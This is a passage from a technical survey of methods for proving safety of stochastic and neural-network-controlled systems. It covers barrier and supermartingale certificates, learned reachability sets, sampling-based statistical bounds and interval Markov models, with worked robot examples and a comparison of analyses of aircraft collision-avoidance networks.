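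*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) derives the same bound from value iteration. The certificate starts from higher values than the exact calculation and replaces each round of averaging with the largest rise possible anywhere. This takes very little computation, but it applies the worst rise to every step of every run.

The bound also grows in a straight line. After 1,100 steps, it reaches 100 percent for the original robot, whose true failure probability is then 63.2 percent. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, review a more general condition that avoids this. In one version, the average after a step may be at most $(1-b)V(s) + b$ for some small $b$, and the failure probability is at most

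$$1 - \big(1 - V(s_0)\big)(1-b)^T.$$

With $b$ = 0.00091 and $V(1)$ = 0.0091, the bound for 1,100 steps is 63.3 percent. The paper also shows that the usual conditions are stricter than necessary in unsafe states, and proposes weaker ones that give tighter bounds.

Certificates can also show that a policy is unsafe. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions for an upper bound on the probability of staying safe, and therefore a lower bound on the probability of failure.

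### A good function and a bad one

If the robot on the line faces normally distributed gusts with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, one possible certificate is $V(x) = x^2/4$, which equals 1 at both edges. The average value of $V$ after a step from $x$ is $x^2/16 + 0.0025$, so $V$ rises by at most 0.0025 per step on average. For a start 1 metre from the centre, the failure bound is 25 percent plus 0.25 percent per step, which is useless over 1,000 steps because it exceeds 100 percent.

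Now take $V(x) = e^{30(x^2-4)}$, which also equals 1 at the edges but is tiny near the centre. For normally distributed gusts, the average after a step is

$$1.58\, e^{18.75x^2 - 120}.$$

The largest rise, about $4.5 \times 10^{-53}$, is at the centre. The starting value is at most $e^{-90}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-40}$, so the failure bound over 1,000 steps is also about $8 \times 10^{-40}$. In the previous section, limiting the gusts gave a bound of 0.06 percent.

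A poor bound may be due to the certificate function rather than the policy, because different valid functions can give different bounds for the same system. Laurenti and Lahijanian give the example of a point that moves at random along a line, in steps with a standard deviation of 0.1. It starts within 0.25 of the centre and has to stay within 1 for ten steps. If $V$ is 0 in safe states and 1 in unsafe ones, its largest expected increase per step, $c$, is about 0.5, because a point at the boundary has an even chance of crossing it. Over ten steps this gives a bound of 5 on the failure probability, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. An optimised polynomial of degree four gives a bound of 17.25 percent. The true failure probability is about 1 percent, even from the worst start.

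To find such polynomials, an algorithm can require the polynomial in each condition to be a sum of squares, which is never negative. The search for coefficients is then a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve. This method also requires polynomial equations of motion, which a closed loop with a neural policy usually doesn't have.

### Training a network as the certificate

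*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) uses a neural network as the certificate function. Its method extends an earlier one by Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), which could prove that a system reaches its target with probability 1 but didn't account for unsafe states.

A reach-avoid supermartingale is a function $V$ of the system's state, used to prove that a run reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − ε. It must be non-negative everywhere, at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/ε in every unsafe state. Outside the target, wherever $V$ is at most 1/ε, its expected value must fall by at least some fixed amount per step. By Ville's inequality, $V$ reaches 1/ε with probability at most ε. The remaining runs must reach the target, because a non-negative function can't keep falling on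 average by a fixed amount forever.

The method repeats a loop of learning and checking:

1. Train a policy with PPO.
2. Train a second network as $V$, with a penalty wherever it violates a condition.
3. Check the conditions on a grid that covers the state space.
4. If the check fails, add the violating points to the training data, refine the grid and train again.

The second round of training can change the policy as well as the certificate. If it does, the proof applies to the final policy, not the original one.

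#### What happens between the grid points

A grid check covers only the grid points, so the proof uses Lipschitz constants to extend the result to the states between them. If a function has Lipschitz constant $L$, its values at two inputs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between those inputs. Let $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ be the constants of the certificate, the equations of motion and the policy, and suppose that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point.

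Moving the starting state by τ changes the policy's action by at most $L_\pi \tau$, and the next state by at most $L_f(L_\pi + 1)\tau$. The value of $V$ after the step therefore changes by at most $L_V L_f (L_\pi + 1)\tau$. The value before the step can also change, by up to $L_V \tau$. At each grid point $\tilde{x}$, the program therefore checks the stricter condition

$$E\big[V(\text{next state})\big] < V(\tilde{x}) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1\big).$$

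For the robot on the line, $L_f$ = 1 and $L_\pi$ = 0.5. If $V$ has a slope of at most 2 and τ is 0.01, the average of $V$ must fall by more than 0.05 at every grid point. This margin is larger than necessary because the formula allows the next position to change 1.5 times as much as the current one, while the policy halves any change. Interval arithmetic overestimated the robot's movement for the same reason.

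The program also needs the average of $V$ over the disturbances, which has no simple formula when $V$ is a neural network. It divides the disturbances into cells, as in the construction of interval MDPs, and weights an upper bound on $V$ for each cell by the cell's probability.

#### Results

Within a three-hour limit, the method certified success probabilities of 93.3 percent for a two-variable linear system, 92.1 percent for a pendulum and 90.4 percent for a collision-avoidance task. Žikelić and colleagues also adapted the earlier method by training its certificate without the unsafe states and computing a safety bound afterwards. This adapted version certified 83.4 percent and 47.9 percent on the first two tasks and failed on the third.

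The next experiment started from policies with very little training. With the policy held fixed, the method found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could change the policy, it certified 96.7 percent for the linear system and 80.9 percent for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. A user who can't modify the policy may therefore get no answer, and the failure doesn't show whether the policy is bad or the search was too weak.

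### Taking the logarithm

A certified success probability of 93 percent still allows seven failures in a hundred runs. Smaller failure probabilities are difficult because $V$ has to climb from 1 at the starting states to 1/ε at the unsafe ones, so

$$L_V \ge \frac{1/\varepsilon - 1}{\text{distance from start to unsafe states}}.$$

If the distance is 1 and ε is one in a million, $L_V$ is at least 999,999. The margin $\tau K$ is then very large unless the grid is extremely fine.

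Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train the network to represent $W = \ln V$ instead. It has to climb only from 0 to ln(1/ε), which is 13.8 for one in a million. The check at a grid point becomes

$$\ln E\big[e^{W(\text{next state})}\big] < W(\tilde{x}) - \tau K,$$

with the Lipschitz constant of $W$ in place of $L_V$. A fixed margin in $W$ is a percentage margin in $V$, so it is large only where $V$ itself is large. In one of their examples, with a required probability of 99.99 percent, the grid can be over 60 times coarser in each dimension. With two variables, that means about 3,600 times fewer points.

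They also compute tighter Lipschitz bounds. The usual bound for a network multiplies the largest amplification in each layer, even if the neurons responsible have little effect on later layers. Weighting neurons by their effect on later layers and treating the ReLU units more precisely reduced the bound for a small example network from 10 to 4. Their program also saves time by refining the grid only around points where a finer grid could help.

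They count a task as solved if at least eight of ten attempts finish within 30 minutes. The times are averages, and the last column comes from their own version of the older method:

| Task | State variables | Highest probability certified | Time | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 s | 99.9% in 699 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 s | None |
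| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s | 80% in 721 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 s | 80% in 252 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 s | Failed at 90% |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 s | None |

On a task with four variables, the new method certified 99.99 percent within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten attempts.

Establishing a failure bound of one in a million by sampling would take about three million finite runs without a failure, at 95 percent confidence. The certificate has no confidence level or time limit, but it stops applying when a run reaches the target. Cao and colleagues point out that the system may then leave the target and become unsafe. For systems that move continuously in time, *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2024) adds a requirement that the system remain in the target region.

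### Which conditions give tight bounds

Cao and colleagues compare several sets of conditions for reach-avoid properties over an unbounded horizon. The most restrictive set uses one function to bound the probability of ever leaving the safe region and another to show that the run reaches the target. If the noise is normally distributed and the safe region is bounded, the system is certain to leave eventually, so these conditions can't certify any positive probability of reaching the target safely, even if nearly every run does so long before leaving.

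The reach-avoid supermartingale doesn't require the system to stay safe forever, but its standard form assumes a known region that no disturbance can push the system out of. For many systems, the only such region is the whole state space.

A tighter set of conditions works with a lower bound $h$ on the probability of success. The function is at most 1 in the target, at most 0 outside the safe region, and elsewhere satisfies

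$$h(s) \le \gamma\, E\big[h(\text{next state})\big]$$

for some discount factor γ just below 1. The discount excludes runs that never get anywhere. If a robot waits at the centre forever, the condition becomes $h \le \gamma h$, which is impossible for a positive $h$. Without γ, the function could be 1 there, although the robot never finishes its task.

For the robot with a task, the best bound from this condition is 82.6 percent with γ = 0.999 and 90.0 percent with γ = 0.9999. The exact probability of success is 90.9 percent, and the bound converges to this value as γ approaches 1. A related set of conditions replaces γ with a second function, which keeps the search convex.

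In one experiment by Cao and colleagues, a system with strong noise had to reach a small disc without leaving a larger one. The most restrictive conditions could not certify even a 15 percent probability of success, while the two tighter sets of conditions certified 65 percent using polynomials of degree 16. On a linear system with very small neural certificates, only the tighter conditions reached 80 percent. With slightly larger networks, the reach-avoid supermartingale also reached 80 percent, so the choice of conditions matters most when the certificate function is simple.

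The neural search failed on two of the four examples, including the two discs, although polynomial certificates existed for both. It can't replace polynomial methods where they apply, but it solved a pendulum-like system whose equations contain a sine, which the polynomial method couldn't handle.

#### Does a certificate always exist?

Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, proved that for the discounted conditions and a single starting state, a certificate exists whenever the true probability of success is strictly above the required one. If a search fails for a policy that meets this requirement, there is still a certificate to find.

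For a whole region of starting states, the question remained open because each state might need its own γ, and these values might come arbitrarily close to 1. Xue and Ong (2026), in *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, proved that a single γ below 1 is enough for a closed and bounded starting region if the equations of motion are continuous and the safe and target regions don't include their boundaries.

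The certificate in that proof can have jumps, which makes it hard to approximate with a polynomial or a network. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) shows that a continuous certificate, and even a polynomial one, exists if the noise spreads the next state out enough. Noise with a bounded density that acts on every state variable is sufficient. For polynomial systems, a search through increasing degrees will then eventually succeed, but the degree needed may be too high for a computer to handle.

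Laurenti and Lahijanian show that a finite abstraction can get as close to the true probability as required by using smaller cells, which takes more computation, whereas even the best certificate of the form $V(s_0) + cT$ may remain far from that probability.

### What the proof needs to know

Reachability analysis needs only the range of the disturbances, but a certificate needs their probabilities because its main condition constrains an average. The neural methods also need a bounded state space, equations of motion with a Lipschitz constant, and a Lipschitz continuous policy. Badings and colleagues also assume that the disturbances are bounded.

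A certificate can allow for some uncertainty if the check uses the worst case. Suppose the robot's chance of falling from the edge is between 0.5 and 2 percent. With $V(1) = 1/55$ and $c = 1/550$, the condition holds throughout this range, and the bound over four steps is 0.73 percent. The abstraction gave an upper bound of 0.56 percent for the same range.

Without a model, one cannot check the average at every state, so barriers fitted to sampled runs can't give this kind of proof. Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, learn a similar function from experience alone, but their safety guarantee assumes that the learned values have no approximation error.

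The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which limits how many variables the method can handle. The grid also has to get finer in each direction as variables are added, because small deviations in all the variables add up to the distance τ. Refining only the difficult areas reduces the number of points, but Badings and colleagues still name the dimension of the state space as the main limit on their method.

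## Sampling used to check or build a formal analysis

The grids used in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and neural certificates become too large beyond about four or five state variables. Counting failures in sampled runs has no such limit, but it doesn't show which states are safe or how the risk grows over a longer horizon. Several methods therefore combine sampling with formal analysis. Some test a safe set learned by a network, some measure a component that nobody can model, and others estimate the probabilities in a Markov model.

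### Learning a safe set and testing it

DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains a neural network to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value function. The network takes a state and a time and outputs a value. Training penalises the network wherever its output violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, so there is no grid to store. The learned function also defines a policy, which in each state takes the action that raises the value fastest.

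A state with a positive value should be safe, but the network makes errors, and its policy may fail from some of these states. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct the learned set by moving the cut-off:

1. Draw N random starting states from the region where the learned value is above the cut-off. The first round uses the whole state space.
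2. Simulate the learned policy from each start.
3. If any run fails, raise the cut-off to the highest learned value among the failed starts and return to step 1.
4. If no run fails, stop.

If a starting state with a learned value of 0.3 leads to a collision, for example, the next round excludes every state with a value of 0.3 or less, including many that are safe.

With ε = 0.001 and β = $10^{-16}$, Lin and Bansal used 75,683 starts per round, while the zero-failure formula would require only about 36,800. Each round is another chance for a bad set to pass by luck, but the loop usually ends after three or four rounds, and 4β is still negligible.

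The method was applied to three cars that drive at constant speed, can only steer, and must not collide. Each car has two position coordinates and a heading, so the system has nine state variables. The correction removed 26 percent of the learned safe set. In a further test of a million starts from the corrected set, five failed.

A uniform cut-off excludes more states than necessary when the errors are concentrated in one place. Lin and Bansal deliberately undertrained a network for a single car, and most of its errors occurred near one heading. They then trained a second network to predict where the policy would fail, sorted the states into ten groups by its predictions, and corrected each group separately. This enlarged the certified set by 35 percent.

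#### Accepting some failures

The 2022 method certifies a set only if the last round has no failures. Lin and Bansal's 2024 method allows failures and uses the binomial sum to bound the fraction of bad starts. For the three cars, they drew 3,684,118 starts. With no failures and β = $10^{-16}$, they could certify that at least 99.999 percent of the set is safe, and the largest such set had a volume of 0.56. Allowing 731 failed starts lowered the certified level to 99.974 percent and raised the volume to 0.81.

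Lin and Bansal call this a small decrease in safety. However, the bound on the fraction of bad starts rose from 1 to 26 in 100,000. The larger set contains the smaller one, so almost all the failures must come from the added layer. About 0.06 percent of the starts in that layer fail, three times the average for the whole set.

They also improved the learned function itself. They simulated the policy from many starts, recorded how close each run came to failure, and retrained the network on the results. Errors that made a state look less safe than it was counted only a thousandth as much as errors in the other direction. A new sample then tested the retrained set. At a certified level of 99.99 percent, the volumes were:

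| Task | State variables | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars | 9 | 0.782 | 0.80 |
| Rocket landing | 6 | 0.334 | 0.366 |
| Rocket landing with no-go zones | 6 | 0 | 0.19 |

Nothing in these simulations is random once a run has started, so a given starting state either always leads to a collision or never does. The 0.01 percent bound therefore limits the fraction of starting states in the set that lead to a collision. An exact value function would determine whether each state is safe, but the sampling result applies only to a start drawn at random from the tested distribution, under the learned policy and in the same simulator. It also doesn't cover worst-case disturbances, which Lin and Bansal name as future work.

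### Sampling only what cannot be modelled

Random simulation is a poor way to find worst-case disturbances. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) show this in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* with a simulated rover whose position estimate becomes less certain while it drives in the dark. They ran 10,000 simulations with random position errors from each state on a grid. The simulations missed many of the unsafe states that the Hamilton-Jacobi analysis found.

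Their analysis keeps the policy fixed and considers the worst case when the perception error can take any value up to a given limit at every moment. It uses an ordinary grid instead of DeepReach, so it can handle only a few state variables, but the result covers every sequence of errors within the limit, apart from the grid's numerical error.

Someone still has to choose the limit on the network's error. In a second example, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second while a network estimates its position and heading from camera images. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated images of the runway. With limits wide enough to contain 99.68 percent of those errors, the analysis showed that the aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds.

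The 99.68 percent figure applies to one error at a time, like the error limit that Akella and colleagues measured on their robots. A run contains many images, so the figure is not the probability of a safe run. The aircraft might well stay safe after an error outside the limits, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

#### Bounding the error over a whole run

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error over whole runs. The robot from the section on reachable sets, which moves along a line, can serve as an example. Suppose a camera misreads its position $x$ by $v$. The robot moves by $-0.5(x+v)$, so its next position is $0.5x - 0.5v$.

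A tester records 1,000 runs and notes the largest camera error in each. Conformal prediction takes the 951st smallest of these errors, say 0.4 metres, as the limit. The camera error in a new run stays within this limit throughout with probability at least 95 percent. Reachability analysis then treats 0.4 metres as a hard limit. From a start within 1 metre of the centre, the next position is within 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 metres of the centre, so the robot stays on the platform. The proof covers every run in which the camera error never exceeds 0.4 metres, so a new run is safe with probability at least 95 percent.

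Because the tester uses only the largest error from each run, errors at successive steps don't have to be independent. The tester could also set the limit at the largest of all 1,000 values, which raises the probability to 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 percent. If that value is 0.9 metres, the next position is within 0.95 metres and the proof still works. In a tighter space, the wider limit might make the proof fail.

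Perception errors are often much larger in some parts of the state space than in others, so Geng and colleagues divide it into regions, find an error limit for each, and split the allowed 5 percent among the regions. They choose the region boundaries with one set of runs and calculate the limits with another. They then enter the limits into Verisig, a reachability tool that uses Taylor models.

They tried this on two simulated systems. One was the mountain car, with a network that estimates its position from blurred images. The other was a small racing car that takes a corner using a laser scanner. The earlier method they compared it with sets a separate limit for each time step. These are the results with the smallest reachable sets for each method:

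| Task | Limits set by | Total size of the sets | Test runs within the limits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 90 steps | Region | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 h |
| Mountain car, 90 steps | Time step | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 h |
| Racing car, 50 steps | Region | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 h |
| Racing car, 50 steps | Time step | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 h |

For the mountain car, the new method made the sets 21 percent smaller but took five times as long. For the racing car, the sets were almost the same size. The car's proven distance from the walls was about 21 centimetres with the new method and just under 20 with the earlier one.

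The long computing times come largely from branching. The racing car always steers as far left or right as it can, so when the estimated error could have either sign, the analysis must follow both possibilities. Geng and colleagues merge branches that look similar. Allowing at most 25 branches per step reduced the time to 49 hours, but the proven distance from the wall fell to 9 centimetres. With 100 branches, the analysis took 109 hours and recovered the full 21 centimetres.

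The 95 percent is an average over calibration sets, as usual in conformal prediction. With 1,500 calibration runs and a single region, the team could claim about 94 percent for its own calibration set, with 95 percent confidence. The result also assumes that the equations of motion are correct and that new runs have the same distribution of starts and perception errors. A different controller would take the car to different places and give the network different inputs, so the team would have to repeat the calibration. Up to 5 percent of runs may exceed the error limits, and the reachability proof doesn't cover them.

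### Estimating the transition probabilities

Suppose a tester knows everything in the original robot's transition table except its chance of falling from the edge. In 10,000 visits to the edge, the robot falls 100 times. The binomial sum gives an upper bound of about 1.18 percent for this chance, at 95 percent confidence. Using it in the four-step formula gives

$$0.0118 \times (0.281 - 0.01 \times 0.0118) \approx 0.0033,$$

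so the failure probability is at most about 0.33 percent, at the same confidence. The true value is 0.281 percent.

About 35,600 four-step runs would produce the same 10,000 visits, and counting the falls in those runs would give almost the same bound. But the tester can place the robot at the edge each time and let it take a single step, which reduces the total from about 142,000 steps to 10,000. The estimate also works for any horizon, without long runs. For 1,000 steps, it gives an upper bound of 66 percent, while the true value is 60 percent.

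Estimating more of the table loosens the bound. Suppose the tester also estimates the robot's chance of moving from the centre to the edge, instead of assuming it is exactly 0.1, and sees that move in 1,000 of 10,000 observed steps. Splitting the permitted 5 percent error between the two estimates raises the four-step bound to about 0.36 percent.

The bound is valid only if the structure of the chain is right. Suppose a robot falls 1 percent of the time when the tester sets it down at the edge, but 3 percent of the time when it arrives there while moving. The table treats both situations as the same state. The real failure probability is then 0.84 percent, and further tests that start with the robot standing still can't reveal the mistake.

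#### Interval models from sampled noise

*Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to continuous systems. It assumes that the equations of motion are linear and known, and that the noise, such as wind, is independent from step to step with an unknown but fixed distribution. The method divides the state space into regions. Each action has a target point, and the noise moves the system away from it. The method adds each recorded noise sample to the target point to get a possible landing place, then counts how many of these places lie in each region.

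These counts give a range for each transition probability, and together the ranges form an interval MDP. The model checker then finds the policy with the best worst-case result. Using the observed frequencies directly would be risky. If the robot happened to fall only 80 times in 10,000 visits, they would give a failure probability of 0.22 percent, which is too low. Badings and colleagues found that policies based on ranges were significantly more robust than those based on single estimates.

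Each end of a range comes from the usual binomial sum, with β/(2N) in place of β. For 100 of 10,000 samples and β = 0.05, the range is about 0.6 to 1.5 percent. The division by 2 allows for an error at either end, and the division by N comes from the proof, which uses the scenario approach. Since the regions are fixed before the sampling, the ordinary binomial limits are also valid and give a narrower range of 0.8 to 1.2 percent.

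A guarantee for the whole model requires all the ranges to be correct at once, so the permitted error has to be divided among all the transitions. Dividing a permitted error of 5 percent among a million transitions raises the upper bound on the robot's chance of falling from the edge only from 1.18 to about 1.6 percent. Badings and colleagues also need fewer estimates, because the outcome of an action depends on its target point and not on where the system was before. They analysed models with hundreds of millions of transitions.

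If the certified probability is too low, the tester can collect more noise samples. An earlier version of the method, described in *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2021), increases the number of samples by a fixed factor each round until PRISM certifies the required probability or the loop reaches its limit. As in other retry loops, the tester should divide β among the rounds.

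These methods design a new policy. Certifying an existing neural policy would also require bounding the actions it chooses within each region, as in the section on abstractions.

#### Which transitions are possible

Over an unbounded horizon, the worst case can depend heavily on whether a probability range includes zero. The robot with a task finishes with probability 0.01 per step from the centre and has a 9.09 percent chance of ever falling. If sampling only narrows the per-step chance of finishing to between 0 and 0.02, then in the worst case the robot never finishes and is certain to fall eventually. If the lower limit is 0.005 instead, the worst-case chance of falling is 16.7 percent.

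*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) avoids this problem for systems with known linear dynamics. The equations determine which transitions exist, so the samples are needed only to estimate their probabilities. With enough samples, every transition is either impossible or has a probability range that excludes zero. When the dynamics are less well known, the method relies on a Lipschitz constant, which can enlarge the estimated sets enough to include transitions that never appear in the data and whose probability ranges start at zero.

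Other methods don't need the equations of motion. According to *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, the earliest data-driven abstractions came from indirect methods, which first fit a model to the data. *DARSY*, a Python tool, builds its abstraction directly from sampled transitions. Nazeri and Soudjani (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, reduce the size of such abstractions by keeping separate probability ranges for each state variable. If each of four variables is divided into 20 intervals, each region and action needs 80 ranges instead of 160,000. On tasks that included a robot with four state variables, the certified probability of success was up to 25 percentage points higher than with an ordinary interval MDP, and the method used up to 23 times less memory.

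#### Policies certified over many environments

A drone may face different weather every day, so its transition probabilities vary. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, treat each day as a random draw from an unknown distribution of environments. They train a policy on one set of environments and test it on another. In each test environment, they estimate an interval MDP from sampled runs and compute a lower bound on the policy's probability of success. The lowest bound becomes the guarantee, and the scenario approach limits the chance that the policy's probability of success in a new environment falls below it.

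One experiment, in which a simulated drone had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, used 300 test environments and up to a million runs in each. It showed with 99 percent confidence that the drone succeeds with probability at least 0.71 in at least 97.3 percent of environments. The 0.71 bound is close to the lowest true probability of success in any of the test environments, which was 0.711. The guarantee is still far too low for a real drone, because it allows up to 31 percent of flights to fail across all environments.

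If the probabilities in each environment were known exactly, 300 environments would be enough to show that the chance of a worse one is at most 1.5 percent, instead of 2.7. But each of the 300 lower bounds has up to a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false could be 3 percent, which is more than the total permitted error of 1 percent. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allow for a few false bounds, without having to know which they are, and this raises the limit to 2.7 percent.

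A tester could avoid the interval models by flying once in each of many random environments and counting failures. This would bound the average failure rate, but the tester couldn't distinguish a policy that fails in 3 percent of flights every day from one that fails in every flight on 3 percent of days. The interval models, however, require the tester to know which transitions are possible. Schnitzer and colleagues note that when the possible transitions are unknown, ordinary statistical model checking in each environment can replace the interval models, although it usually works only for a finite horizon.

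### Reachable sets fitted to sampled runs

Some methods estimate the reachable set from samples. In *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025) simulate runs from random starts and fit a region around the states where they end. The region combines two or three rounded shapes, which an optimiser makes as narrow as possible while keeping the end state of every training run inside. They then test the region on new runs and use the binomial sum to bound the probability that a future run ends outside it.

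With a fixed budget of 3,000 runs, the tester has to decide how many to use for fitting and how many for testing. For a chaotic oscillator with β = $10^{-9}$, the bounds were:

| Runs for fitting | Runs for testing | Bound on ending outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,990 | 77.6% |
| 100 | 2,900 | 8.9% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 1.8% |
| 2,900 | 100 | 21.4% |
| 2,990 | 10 | 87.4% |

Fitting the region to very few runs makes it too small, so many test runs end outside it. The bound is weak when there are very few test runs, even if the region is good.

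The alternative, using all 3,000 runs for fitting and counting the samples that determined the solution, gave a bound of 3.5 percent. It took 22 minutes, compared with about 15 seconds for fitting on some runs and testing on the rest. For a four-rotor drone with six state variables, the best split gave a bound of 1.9 percent in under a minute, while using all the runs for fitting gave 5.1 percent and took five and a half hours. With β at one in a billion, picking the best of nine splits afterwards hardly weakens the guarantee.

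These bounds cover only the state at the end of a run, and the system could hit an obstacle before then. Dietrich and colleagues also fitted a reachable tube, which is meant to contain the state at every time step. For a simple linear system, 138 of 1,500 test runs (9.2 percent) left the tube at some point, which is below the bound of 14.4 percent.

A tester concerned with only one obstacle can bound how often the oscillator ends there without fitting a region. If none of the 3,000 runs ends there, the zero-failure formula gives a bound of 0.69 percent at the same confidence. The fitted region is useful when someone adds obstacles later, because its bound applies to any obstacle outside it.

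#### What it would take to cover every run

One might hope to turn such a result into a proof by enlarging the fitted region slightly. Dietrich and colleagues show why this rarely works in many dimensions. Suppose the starting states fill a ball of radius 1, and sampling has shown that at most a fraction ε of them are bad. The bad states could form a smaller ball of radius $\varepsilon^{1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of state variables. For ε = 0.001, the possible radius is:

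| State variables | Radius of the bad region |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 0.56 |

With twelve variables, a region containing only one start in a thousand can therefore extend more than halfway from the centre of the ball to its surface. If the system has Lipschitz constant $L$, a run from the middle of the bad region can end up to $L\varepsilon^{1/d}$ outside the fitted region, so the tester would have to enlarge the fitted region by that much.

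Limiting the enlargement to γ takes at least about $(L/\gamma)^d$ samples. For $L/\gamma$ = 10, this is 100 samples with two variables, a million with six and a trillion with twelve. Placing the sample points in a regular pattern instead of at random doesn't remove the exponential growth. The tester also needs a reliable value for $L$, and Dietrich and colleagues point out that anyone who knows this much about the system can often compute an enclosure by conventional reachability analysis.

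## Systems examined with more than one method

The robots in the earlier sections are simple enough to analyse by every method. Most published studies apply one method to one system, so they rarely show how the methods' results compare on a realistic policy. Aircraft collision avoidance is the best-documented exception, because researchers have applied several methods to closely related neural networks.

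### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system from the first section, belongs to the ACAS X family. Its lookup table has 120 million states and takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes networks trained to reproduce the table in 2.4 megabytes. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) presents two open-source imitations of ACAS X, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, built because some of the real systems were not public. All these networks learned from tables produced by dynamic programming instead of learning by trial and error, but they are checked with the same methods as other neural policies.

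In the following comparison, "collision" means a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally while too close in altitude. The equipped aircraft is the one that carries the system.

| Analysis | Networks | Assumed intruder | Result | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (Julian and colleagues) | ACAS Xu | Random manoeuvres modelled on real flights, with sensor noise | Collision probability about 0.01% | 1.5 million encounters |
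| Single decisions (Katz and colleagues) | VerticalCAS | None needed | List of possible advisories in each cell | 11 minutes |
| Forward reachability (Julian and Kochenderfer) | HorizontalCAS | Fixed speed, turns of up to 1° per second | No collision possible | 227 processor hours |
| Backward reachability (Bak and Tran) | ACAS Xu | Straight flight at any constant speed up to 1,200 ft/s | Collisions found | Usually under a minute |
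| The same, with the equipped aircraft at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s | ACAS Xu | The same | Safe with rounded inputs | 32 minutes |
| Probability bound (Katz and colleagues) | VerticalCAS | Random vertical acceleration of up to g/8 | Collision probability at most 6.05% | 10 days on 9 cores |

The simulation figures and the 227 hours are as Bak and Tran report them.

#### Simulated encounters

With 1.5 million encounters, the sampling error in a figure of 0.01 percent is small and matters less than whether the simulated encounters resemble the traffic the aircraft will meet. Julian and colleagues also found that the network did better than the table it replaced on most measures of safety and efficiency.

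Simulation studies often compare the number of collisions with and without the system. Bak and Tran object that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, for example if it prevents a hundred collisions and causes five.

They also tested whether simulation would have found their counterexamples. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters under the same assumptions as their search, drawing starting positions and speeds from the whole operating range. When the aircraft flew at the same altitude, each batch contained 17 collisions on average. When their altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one collision in 21 million encounters. A tester who ran one batch of converging encounters would have a 93 percent chance of seeing no collision, and could then correctly claim with 95 percent confidence that the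 collision probability was at most two in a million.

The backward search found collisions of both kinds, including some at speeds where the simulations had found none. In 150 million simulations with the aircraft at the same altitude, the fastest equipped aircraft to collide was flying at 452 feet per second, but the search found a collision at 882. With converging altitudes, the corresponding speeds were 343 in the simulations and 964 in the search. These collisions may be extremely rare, but an engineer can't use a sampled bound to find and fix them.

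#### Single decisions

Early checks of the prototype covered rules such as "advise a strong right turn when the intruder approaches from the left". Julian and Kochenderfer call these rules sanity checks because satisfying them doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will stay apart over time.

One of Bak and Tran's counterexamples shows a fault that such checks could easily miss. In a 159-second encounter with a slow intruder, the system switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the equipped aircraft, and its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The two bearings describe almost the same situation but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the collision. A check that varies the inputs slightly around one of these bearings would not compare it with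 the other.

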